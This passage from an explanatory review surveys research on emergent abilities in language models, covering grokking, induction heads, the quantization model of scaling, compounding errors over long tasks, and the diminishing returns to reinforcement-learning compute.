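*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracks abilities during training in ten versions of each of five Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly and at random points, when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task.

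All these models are tiny next to commercial ones, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see how much they differ. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models succeeded more reliably, so luck may matter little for abilities that need only a small part of a large model's capacity, but it could still matter for abilities at the edge of what the largest models can do. If a developer trains one very expensive model and it can't do something, the cause may be bad luck rather than a ceiling on capability.

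### Predicting the jump

Even a real jump in ability may be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when models that do no better than chance on a task will start to improve. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples of one task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on more examples raised this threshold further.

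They described the score with the formula

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pre-training loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. The score stays at B until the loss falls to E, then rises with slope A. The team fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a second formula for the point at which improvement starts:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The team estimated the constants k, α and C from the results. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

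The researchers tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of models with public copies saved at many points in training. They based their predictions only on the 3-billion-parameter copies, nearly all of which scored close to chance, and checked them against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter copies. On MMLU, they could predict when scores would start to improve from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. The table gives the results for all four tests.

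| Test | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which is quite generous. By the re-fitted DeepMind formula, the losses of models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters differ by only about 0.1 when each is trained on a trillion tokens. This comparison is rough because the formula and the predictions involve different text, and the team's main predictions were often much closer than 0.1. The researchers also chose tests on which they already knew larger models had improved. The method has not yet been tested on the harder case, in which nobody knows whether an improvement is coming.

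The researchers made one prediction of that kind, for a difficult programming test called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They estimated that models trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no such model to test this.

Two to four times the compute is little warning, because by Ord's figures each GPT model used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's test scores from models with a thousandth of its compute, but only for tasks the smaller models had already begun to succeed at.

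Scores can be hard to predict even when they don't jump suddenly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). Such a curve would let a developer use small models to predict the scores of larger ones. On the other 28 tasks (61%), scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden breakthrough. Because only some of these 28 tasks showed breakthroughs, the 61% is not the share of abilities that are emergent.

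Small choices by the researchers could change the result. On the CommonsenseQA test, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of experiments seemed to show no trend only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from just two projects and think better methods might make scores more predictable.

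The text used to measure loss also mattered. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on a collection called RedPajama. Lourie and colleagues compared the models' scores on a conversational question-answering test at a given loss. The training collection that seemed better depended on whether they measured the loss on C4 or on computer code.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Du and colleagues that models with the same loss get the same scores, but they trained all their models on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work in which loss still corresponded to ability across different model sizes, designs and tokenizers, as long as the training data stayed the same. It also notes that well-chosen measures reduce irregular results but don't eliminate them.

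Even if loss perfectly matched ability, not every score would be predictable. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, models with a loss above 2.2 were only guessing on MMLU. Someone with only those results would know that models with the same loss do equally well on the test. They could also use the smooth scaling laws of pre-training to predict when a model would reach 2.2, but they couldn't predict that scores would start to improve there.

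### When all-or-nothing scoring is right

People often need the whole answer to be right. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten reaches the wrong person, and a computer program with one wrong character may not run. Snell and colleagues point out that the measures people care about, including in policy decisions, are often all-or-nothing. If a model can help someone build malicious software only when it gets every part right, a score that gives partial credit could understate how abruptly the danger grows.

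For these users, the rise from 11% to 90% in the table of ten-token answers is a real change, even though the model's accuracy on each token improved smoothly. They might start checking the model's work instead of doing the work themselves. Someone who wants a rough first draft may notice no jump, because a draft with two mistakes is nearly as useful as one with none. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no research on whether people's judgements of quality have such thresholds.

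If the mirage argument is right and all-or-nothing scoring causes a jump, researchers can forecast it by tracking accuracy on each token in smaller models and estimating when complete answers will become reliable. They can't do that if the model's underlying ability also changes abruptly.

All-or-nothing scoring can also make scores level off. When accuracy on each token rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the score for ten-token answers rises only from 90% to 99%, and further gains barely change it. The model nonetheless makes a tenth as many errors as before, which matters a great deal on longer tasks.

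### Errors over long tasks

Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that LLMs are unsuited to long answers. In his 2024 interview with Fridman, he said that each token a model produces has some chance of taking it away from any reasonable answer. If that chance is e for every token, the model's chance of still being on track after n tokens is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun acknowledged that treating the errors as independent was a strong assumption.

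Reasoning models often write many thousands of tokens and still reach the right answer. If errors were independent and any single error ruined the answer, a 50% chance of success over 10,000 tokens would require an error rate of about 0.007% per token. Either such errors are that rare, or models recover from some of them. Both are plausible, since many tokens are easy to get right because a sentence can be worded in different ways without changing its meaning, and a model that checks its work can correct mistakes.

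The formula alone doesn't imply a ceiling, because for any length of task, some error rate is low enough to make success likely. It would imply a ceiling only if scaling could not reduce the error rate below a certain level, and LeCun's arithmetic doesn't show that.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) takes up the same arithmetic from the other direction. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with overall probability s is

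H = ln s ÷ ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. For even odds, s is 0.5, and H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps at even odds of success | Steps at a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a short test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. A user who needs a 90% chance of success still has to choose tasks less than a sixth as long as a user who accepts a 50% chance.

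Returns on compute may still shrink. Suppose errors per step fall as slowly as the removable part of the loss in the re-fitted DeepMind formula, which halves with each 50-fold increase in compute. Each 50-fold increase would then double the length of task a model can handle, and a tenfold increase in length would take about 400,000 times the compute. This is only an illustration, because errors on a particular task may fall much faster or slower than average loss. But it shows that the growing value of small accuracy gains may not make up for the growing amount of compute they require. Researchers have to measure how quickly models have come to handle longer tasks, and they use time horizons to do so.

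*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested how long models could carry out a simple procedure without making a mistake. The synthetic task required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. Over many turns, it was given words from the list and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were so close to perfect at a single turn that a one-turn test would have shown hardly any benefit from size.

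The formula for H assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step and that the model never corrects itself. In the experiment, accuracy fell as the task went on. The researchers suspected that models did worse when the record of earlier turns contained their own mistakes, and tested this by inserting errors into that record. The more errors they inserted, the more new mistakes the models made.

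In this respect, LeCun was too optimistic about ordinary LLMs, because one error made others more likely. Larger models still showed this effect, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

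## Abrupt changes during training

The jumps described so far appear when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. Abrupt changes also happen within a single training run. In two cases, researchers have worked out in some detail what changed inside the network.

### Melting ice and neural networks

Ice at −10°C is much like ice at −1°C, but at 0°C it melts and its density jumps by about 9%. In a phase change like this, a smooth change in a condition such as temperature produces an abrupt change in the material as a whole. The jump can be in a property itself, such as density, or in how fast the property changes. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism gradually as it heats up, until the decline ends sharply at about 770°C with none left. Strictly, a phase change is perfectly sharp only in a system with infinitely many particles, but a glass of water has about 10²⁵ molecules,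 enough to make the difference negligible.

Machine-learning researchers use the term much more loosely, for almost any rapid change in what a network does or how it computes. The comparison with physics would require the change to get sharper in larger networks, but researchers rarely check whether it does. They also apply the term both to changes during training and to differences between models of different sizes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, lists the arithmetic that appears at 13 billion parameters alongside stages that a model goes through during training.

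*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for abrupt changes during the training of a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare. It argues that such changes would support the view that emergent abilities are real and not just a product of how researchers score or plot results. But an experiment on one small model can show only that training is sometimes abrupt, not what happens as models grow.

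For some skills, a sudden jump during training can also appear as a jump between model sizes. If larger models need less text to learn a skill, and every model trains on the same amount, training may end after the large models have learned it but before the small ones have.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in arithmetic tables. One experiment used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters. It received each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

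Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training examples right by memorising them. Its accuracy on unseen examples barely improved until about 100,000 steps, then climbed close to perfect after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this late move from memorising to generalising "grokking".

Anyone who had stopped the experiment at 50,000 steps would have seen a long plateau and might reasonably have concluded that the network could only memorise. Other plateaus lasted until training ended. With the expression x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. This result does not show whether more training would have helped.

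Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found out what happens during such a plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and then worked out how the finished network got its answers. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. This gives the right result because a full turn around a circle leads back to the start, just as 113 counts as 0. To choose an answer, the network gave each candidate c a score that was roughly a weighted sum of five terms of the form

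cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add, and k was 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer. At wrong answers they tend to disagree, so their sum is lower.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five, so the network did depend on them.

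They then went back through training and measured two losses. The first, with only the five frequencies kept, showed how well the angle method already worked. The second, on the training examples with those frequencies removed, showed how much the network still relied on memorization. The table shows the results, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on unseen sums |
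|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training examples | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The angle method forms gradually and takes over from memory | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The remaining memorised answers disappear | Falls suddenly |

The network had been making steady progress for about 8,000 epochs before the test results showed it. It changed because of weight decay, a common training setting that keeps pushing parameters towards zero. The angle method needs smaller parameters than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it. The network did not grok without weight decay or something similar.

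The delay depends heavily on how researchers set up the training. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the losses on training and unseen examples fell sharply at the same time. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. They did this by controlling the size of the parameters at the start of training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally.

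Hidden progress gives some reason to hope that a plateau will end, but it is hard to use as a forecast. Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only because they already had the finished network and knew which five frequencies to look for. Even with the measures, they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

It is also unclear how much grokking matters for large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) claims the first evidence that generalisation can come well after memorisation in large-scale pre-training, from a model with 7 billion parameters. Such a delay doesn't have to end in a sudden jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents grokking as a possible way for models to keep improving when new text runs out. The original experiments suggest that this could require much longer training. On one task, when the training set was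 25 to 30% of the table, each percentage point of data that Power and colleagues removed raised the typical training time by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points makes training five to eight times as long.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes an abrupt change in ordinary language models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to take information from. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that attaches to each token a record of the token before it. If the text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the induction head finds the token that followed "Mrs" earlier and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. This works for any repeated sequence, including random tokens the model has never seen together.

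The Anthropic team examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how well each model used its context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap widened to about 0.4 and stayed there. On a geometric average, the model then gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with at most 1.16 times before.

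Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss also briefly fell faster, leaving a small bump in the loss curve. Because the curve averages over many kinds of text, a visible bump suggests a widespread change in the model's behaviour. Olsson and colleagues tentatively compared this change to ice melting. Some predictions got worse. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

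This change is abrupt during training but hardly depends on model size. Models with 13 million and 13 billion parameters underwent it after similar amounts of text and ended up with about the same gap of 0.4. Only ordinary one-layer models did not, because an induction head depends on an earlier layer. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) likewise found that a simple formula based on batch size (the amount of text used in each training step) and context size predicts when induction heads will form, regardless of model size.

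The evidence that induction heads make models better at using context is much stronger for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues altered some one-layer transformers so that a single layer could do the job of two, and these models then went through the change too. Altered two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. When the team removed induction heads from small models that consisted only of attention layers, almost all of the benefit from context disappeared. They did not run this test on the large models, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each from the whole of training. The evidence for the large models was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as the use of context improved. Both could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine the work of different layers.

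Later removal experiments partly support their explanation. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on an artificial sequence task to chance. The performance of a 3-billion-parameter model fell sharply but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports weaker results from removing only the top induction head in small open models. The effect was clear in three of them but small in the GPT-2 family.

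The broader claim that induction heads account for most learning from context has held up less well. Olsson and colleagues measured how much extra text helps prediction, but people often care more about whether a model can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that this ability depends mainly on other heads, called function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also finds that removing function-vector heads hurts performance on few-example tasks more than removing induction heads does. In two of its models, though, induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text, which is closer to what Olsson and colleagues measured.

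### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Induction heads are unusual because their formation is visible on the loss curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn through a great many jumps too small to see. Under this proposal, knowledge comes in separate pieces, or "quanta", each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum could be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a numbered list. As in the word-frequency explanation of scaling laws, the frequencies of these quanta follow a power law, and networks learn the most common ones first.

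A simple case shows how this produces a smooth curve. Suppose each piece of text requires exactly one skill, and the k-th most common skill has frequency

1 ÷ (k × (k + 1))

The most common skill then covers half of all text, the next a sixth and the one after that a twelfth. Each frequency equals 1 ÷ k − 1 ÷ (k + 1), so when we add up the frequencies of all the skills after the n-th, everything cancels except 1 ÷ (n + 1). That is the share of text that still needs a skill the model lacks. If the loss is 4 on text that needs a missing skill and 1 on all other text, then

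average loss = 1 + 3 ÷ (n + 1)

| Skills learned | Text that needs a missing skill | Average loss | Reduction from learning the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| 99 | 1% | 1.03 | 0.0003 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1.003 | 0.000003 |

The loss above the floor of 1 very nearly follows a power law. When the model learns its hundredth skill, the loss on text that requires that skill drops from 4 to 1, but the average loss falls by only 0.0003.

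If a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill, it will learn 9 skills from 10,000 pieces of text and 99 from a million. A hundredfold increase in data therefore cuts the loss above the floor to a tenth.

More generally, if the frequencies fall in proportion to k^−(1 + α), the loss above the floor falls in proportion to n^−α. The example's α of 1 is far too high. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia language models as their size increased. Taken at face value, that exponent means a model needs about 4,200 times as many skills to halve the loss above the floor.

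They first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to decide whether the sum of three particular digits, out of 100 binary digits, was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. Small networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, while the average loss fell as a power law. The researchers had built the right structure into the data, so this shows that the mechanism can work when that structure is present.

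In real language, though, the pattern was less clear. Across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens takes several skills. They admit that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run of each size. They also sorted 10,000 predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill, and measured how quickly the groups shrank from the most common to the rarest. The slope was −1.24, compared with the −1.08 their theory predicted. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would also fit many others.

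*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps, and proposes a rival model in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes. Barkeshli and colleagues' random-network experiment is also a difficulty for the quantization model, because loss followed a power law even though the data contained none. Whether or not the quantization model correctly explains scaling laws, it shows that sudden learning is compatible with smooth loss.

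### Jumps inside larger models

The best evidence from larger models comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. In more than 110 runs, they trained models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens of real text, and tracked the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of test passages. On a typical token that the model learned, the loss stayed high, dropped over a fairly short period, and then levelled off. Models in independent runs learned the same token at about the same point, so the timing was not just luck.

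Many tokens had their drop early in training and progressively fewer had it later, roughly following a power law. Wang and colleagues closely reconstructed the rate at which the total loss fell by giving every token the same average drop and changing only its timing. When they used the timings to choose which text to emphasise in training, the loss fell 11% faster.

This supports the central idea of the quantization model in much larger networks. It doesn't show that learning comes in indivisible pieces, because the team fitted a smooth S-shaped curve with one main drop to each token. A token that improved in several smaller stages would still get a single learning time.

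In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate such stages. They split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, on the theory that different skills involve different directions. In a small model that added three-digit numbers, ordinary loss curves showed when it learned each digit position. The new method also picked out the skill of carrying a digit. They also report interpretable breakthroughs in English text.

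Grammar is a more familiar example. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Pythia-1B chose the grammatical sentence about half the time, no better than chance, after 128 million tokens of training. After 4 billion, it was right more than 90% of the time. Training text increased about thirtyfold over that period, but the period was little more than 1% of the whole run, so whether the change looks sudden depends on whether the graph uses a logarithmic or linear scale for training text. OLMo-1B, a model of similar size, improved in several stages. Its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its internal activity kept changing until 3 trillion.

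Sudden changes can also make a model worse at something. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tracked how language models learned to match verbs to their subjects. It found breakthroughs that improved performance on some kinds of sentence while substantially reducing it on others, and the average score could hide both effects.

### Skills that have not appeared

Sceptics who point to slow, steady improvement in loss therefore have poor evidence that a model won't suddenly gain a particular skill.

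But past jumps are also poor evidence that a network will acquire a skill it lacks. Researchers usually study how a skill formed in networks that already have it, so the best-known cases are nearly all successes. Networks that memorised examples of x³ + xy² + y but never learned the general rule get much less attention.

The quantization model offers a way to estimate how long a language model might take to learn a missing skill. Suppose the skill helps to predict one token in 100 billion, and the language model needs 1,000 examples to learn it. It would have to train on 10¹⁴ tokens, about 70 times as many as Chinchilla did. Developers could reduce that number by adding text that uses the skill more often. But if a skill never helps to predict the training text, training won't favor learning it, however much of that text is used. The loss curve would not show whether a missing skill is very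 rare in the text or absent from it.

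## Whether newer training methods count as a new engine

Reinforcement learning (RL) reinforces whatever helps a model succeed at a task, so it might teach skills that predicting text never would. A limit on one training method therefore need not limit the whole field, just as aviation got past the propeller's limits by changing engines. Between late 2024 and early 2025, AI developers changed what they were scaling. People still disagree about whether this change was a new engine or only got more out of the old one.

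### The disappointing models of 2024

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The Information reported that employees who had used OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, found that it improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said it might not beat earlier models at coding. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Developers had filled the gap with text written by older models, which made the new model resemble the older ones.

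OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In a May 2025 interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord said GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and was worse at quite a few things. He thought the curve had bent somewhere between the two models.

But a tenfold increase in compute was much smaller than the 70-fold increases between earlier GPT generations. Under the re-fitted DeepMind formula, a 70-fold increase cuts the loss above the floor by about half, while a tenfold increase cuts it by about a third. Some of the disappointment may have come from expecting the tenfold increase to bring as much progress as a full generation.

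GPT-4.5's loss may have stayed on its curve. Ord later said he had no reason to think otherwise, and that he meant the practical gains had shrunk. He gave the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it read more rhymes, but it would not become much more useful. Similarly, a model that has already read most books may gain little from more Reddit comments. GPT-4.5 therefore suggests that the text developers had left to add was teaching models less of what people wanted from them. It is only weak evidence of a ceiling on prediction.

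It is hard to tell whether larger pre-training runs have brought worthwhile gains since then. Scott Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that LLMs still seem to get better results with scale, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from pre-training and how much from the RL that follows it. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for each. A larger pre-training run could also help mainly by making later RL more effective. GPT-4.5 was not a test of this because OpenAI released it without training it to reason at length.

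### Learning from attempts

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, three months before it announced o3. The company didn't publish its training method in detail, but researchers elsewhere have described how such training works.

In a typical version, the model writes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. If checking its work or trying a second approach leads to more correct answers, training makes the model do these things more often.

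If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is only 0.16%. RL therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally, and pre-training largely determines which those are. Developers can start with easier problems and work up, but only where they can reliably check the answers.

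RL also gives the model much less information to learn from than pre-training does. In pre-training, the model gets a correction for every token in the text, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and get a single score. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute.

Ord compares pre-training to an employee's education, and inference compute to the time the employee gets to spend on a job. With more inference compute, a reasoning model can write a draft, criticise it and revise it.

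A model can also make many separate attempts and choose the most common answer. An early version of o3 did this with 1,024 attempts at each ARC puzzle, writing about 50 pages per attempt. This method can only help so much, because with enough attempts it will almost certainly pick the answer the model is most likely to give, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

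In an October 2025 essay, Ord tried to estimate how quickly the returns to RL shrink. He used OpenAI's charts of its models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One was the straight-line o1 chart he had discussed in *The Scaling Paradox*. The table gives his readings of the charts.

| What OpenAI increased | Increase in compute | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
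| Inference compute for o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% |
| RL compute for o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% |
| RL compute from early o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% |

Ord concluded that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much inference compute, or about 10,000 times as much RL compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten, so increasing RL compute tenfold helps only about as much as tripling inference compute. This roughly matched another chart comparing o1 with o3, which Ord estimated used about ten times as much RL compute. In that chart, o1 had to generate about three times as much output as o3 to get the same score.

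He also thought that RL itself accounted for the smaller part of the improvement in the first reasoning models. RL raised scores somewhat at the same reasoning length, but it raised them more by letting a model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

RL was still inexpensive to scale up at first, because developers had spent so little on it. The table shows how the total cost of training grows with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

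| RL compute, as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute, if pre-training is 1 | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had reached the third row. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind and might get one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, he expected developers to rely mostly on inference compute, which costs money every time the model runs.

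To compare RL with pre-training, Ord used earlier estimates that 100 times the training compute gives about the same gain as 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, matching one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL compute. He considered that unaffordable for the foreseeable future. On these estimates, returns to RL would shrink steeply, but he did not claim that RL has a ceiling.

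The exact figures are uncertain because small errors in reading a slope produce large errors in the compute estimate. If 100 times the compute raises a score from 33% to 66%, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much. The third row of the first table implies about 7,400 times. Ord's 10,000 is a round number. The o1 charts are also hard to read precisely because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis.

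The slope also depends on the test. Scores cannot go above 100%, so a straight line can only be the middle of an S-shaped curve, as Ord accepts. The line will be steep if the questions are about equally hard, because a model will start to solve most of them at about the same point, and shallow if their difficulty varies widely. Comparing RL and inference on the same test reduces this problem, but the comparison with pre-training doesn't use the same test.

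The charts also describe one company's training methods at one time. A better method could produce a steeper line, and o3 may have differed from o1 in more than its RL compute. Ord found that o3 used about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores. That would fit his rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute, but he had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this doesn't confirm the rule.

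Even if Ord's rule is right, RL may stay worthwhile longer than the comparison suggests. Suppose a developer has spent R on RL and expects to spend D on running the model over its lifetime. Ten times the RL compute costs an extra 9R, while three times the inference compute costs an extra 2D. Under the rule, both give the same improvement, so more RL is cheaper whenever D is more than 4.5 times R. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, that could be true long after RL has overtaken pre-training.

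### A ceiling on a set of mathematics problems

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns to RL directly. Working mostly at Meta, they trained models on mathematics problems and fitted the results with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is that share at the start, and C is the RL compute. The curve is S-shaped, A is its upper limit, and B sets how steep it is. The model has made half of its eventual gain when C reaches C_mid.

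The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run, and the curve closely predicted the rest. The fitted limit was 64.5%.

This is the closest thing to a measured ceiling in the debate over scaling. It applies to the average success rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that the researchers set aside at random from the collection of about 53,000 they used for training. They measured it for one model trained repeatedly on the same problems, with one set of training choices and a cap on answer length. They did not find a limit on what RL can teach, or on what the model could learn from other problems.

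Within those conditions, though, the returns did more than shrink. The table compares two of the fitted curves, from runs that differed in batch size (the number of attempts the model learned from in each training step).

| GPU-hours | Share of eventual gain, batch of 768 (limit 61%) | Share of eventual gain, batch of 2,048 (limit 64.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 70% | 15% |
| 16,000 | 97% | 66% |
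| 100,000 | 99.9% | 98% |

With the smaller batch, increasing compute from 16,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours would add only about 3% of the eventual gain. A developer who stopped at 4,000 hours would probably choose the smaller batch, even though its performance levels off at a lower point.

Other choices also raised the limit:

| Change | Fitted limit before | Fitted limit after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, in an early version of the method | 52% | 61% |
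| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61% | 64.5% |
| A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 71% |

Khatri and colleagues estimated that these limits have a margin of error of about two percentage points. In early tests, changing the formula that turns scores into adjustments to the model's parameters also raised the limit substantially.

The effect of rounding errors shows why a fitted limit should not be treated as a fact about RL. One program wrote the attempts and another adjusted the model, and because of small numerical differences, they calculated different probabilities for the same tokens. A curve fitted before this was fixed would have shown a ceiling of 52%, which was nine points too low because of the rounding errors.

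Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached its limit. These included how to average the adjustments over attempts, how to put the marks on a common scale, and whether to penalise long answers. The paper is inconsistent about two more choices: dropping problems the model has mastered, and the way the two programs run in parallel. Its summary says both mostly affect speed, but elsewhere it says both raise the limit.

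When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in their final method, the limit hardly changed. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that method, although it still helped Scout. A choice that raises the limit of one method may therefore only speed up another, or do almost nothing.

Model size had the largest effect of the changes to the final method. Scout passed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, also calls model size the most important of the four things the study scaled. A stronger starting model seems to gain more from RL, which is indirect evidence that investment in pre-training is still worthwhile. But Scout differs from the smaller model in design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of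 pre-training compute.

Khatri and colleagues chose an S-curve, a formula with a built-in ceiling. They also tried a power law with a ceiling, which predicted a limit of 100% when fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when fitted from 5,000. Results levelled off near 65%, so the S-curve predicted better in this case. Researchers who stop early may not be able to tell which curve their results will follow.

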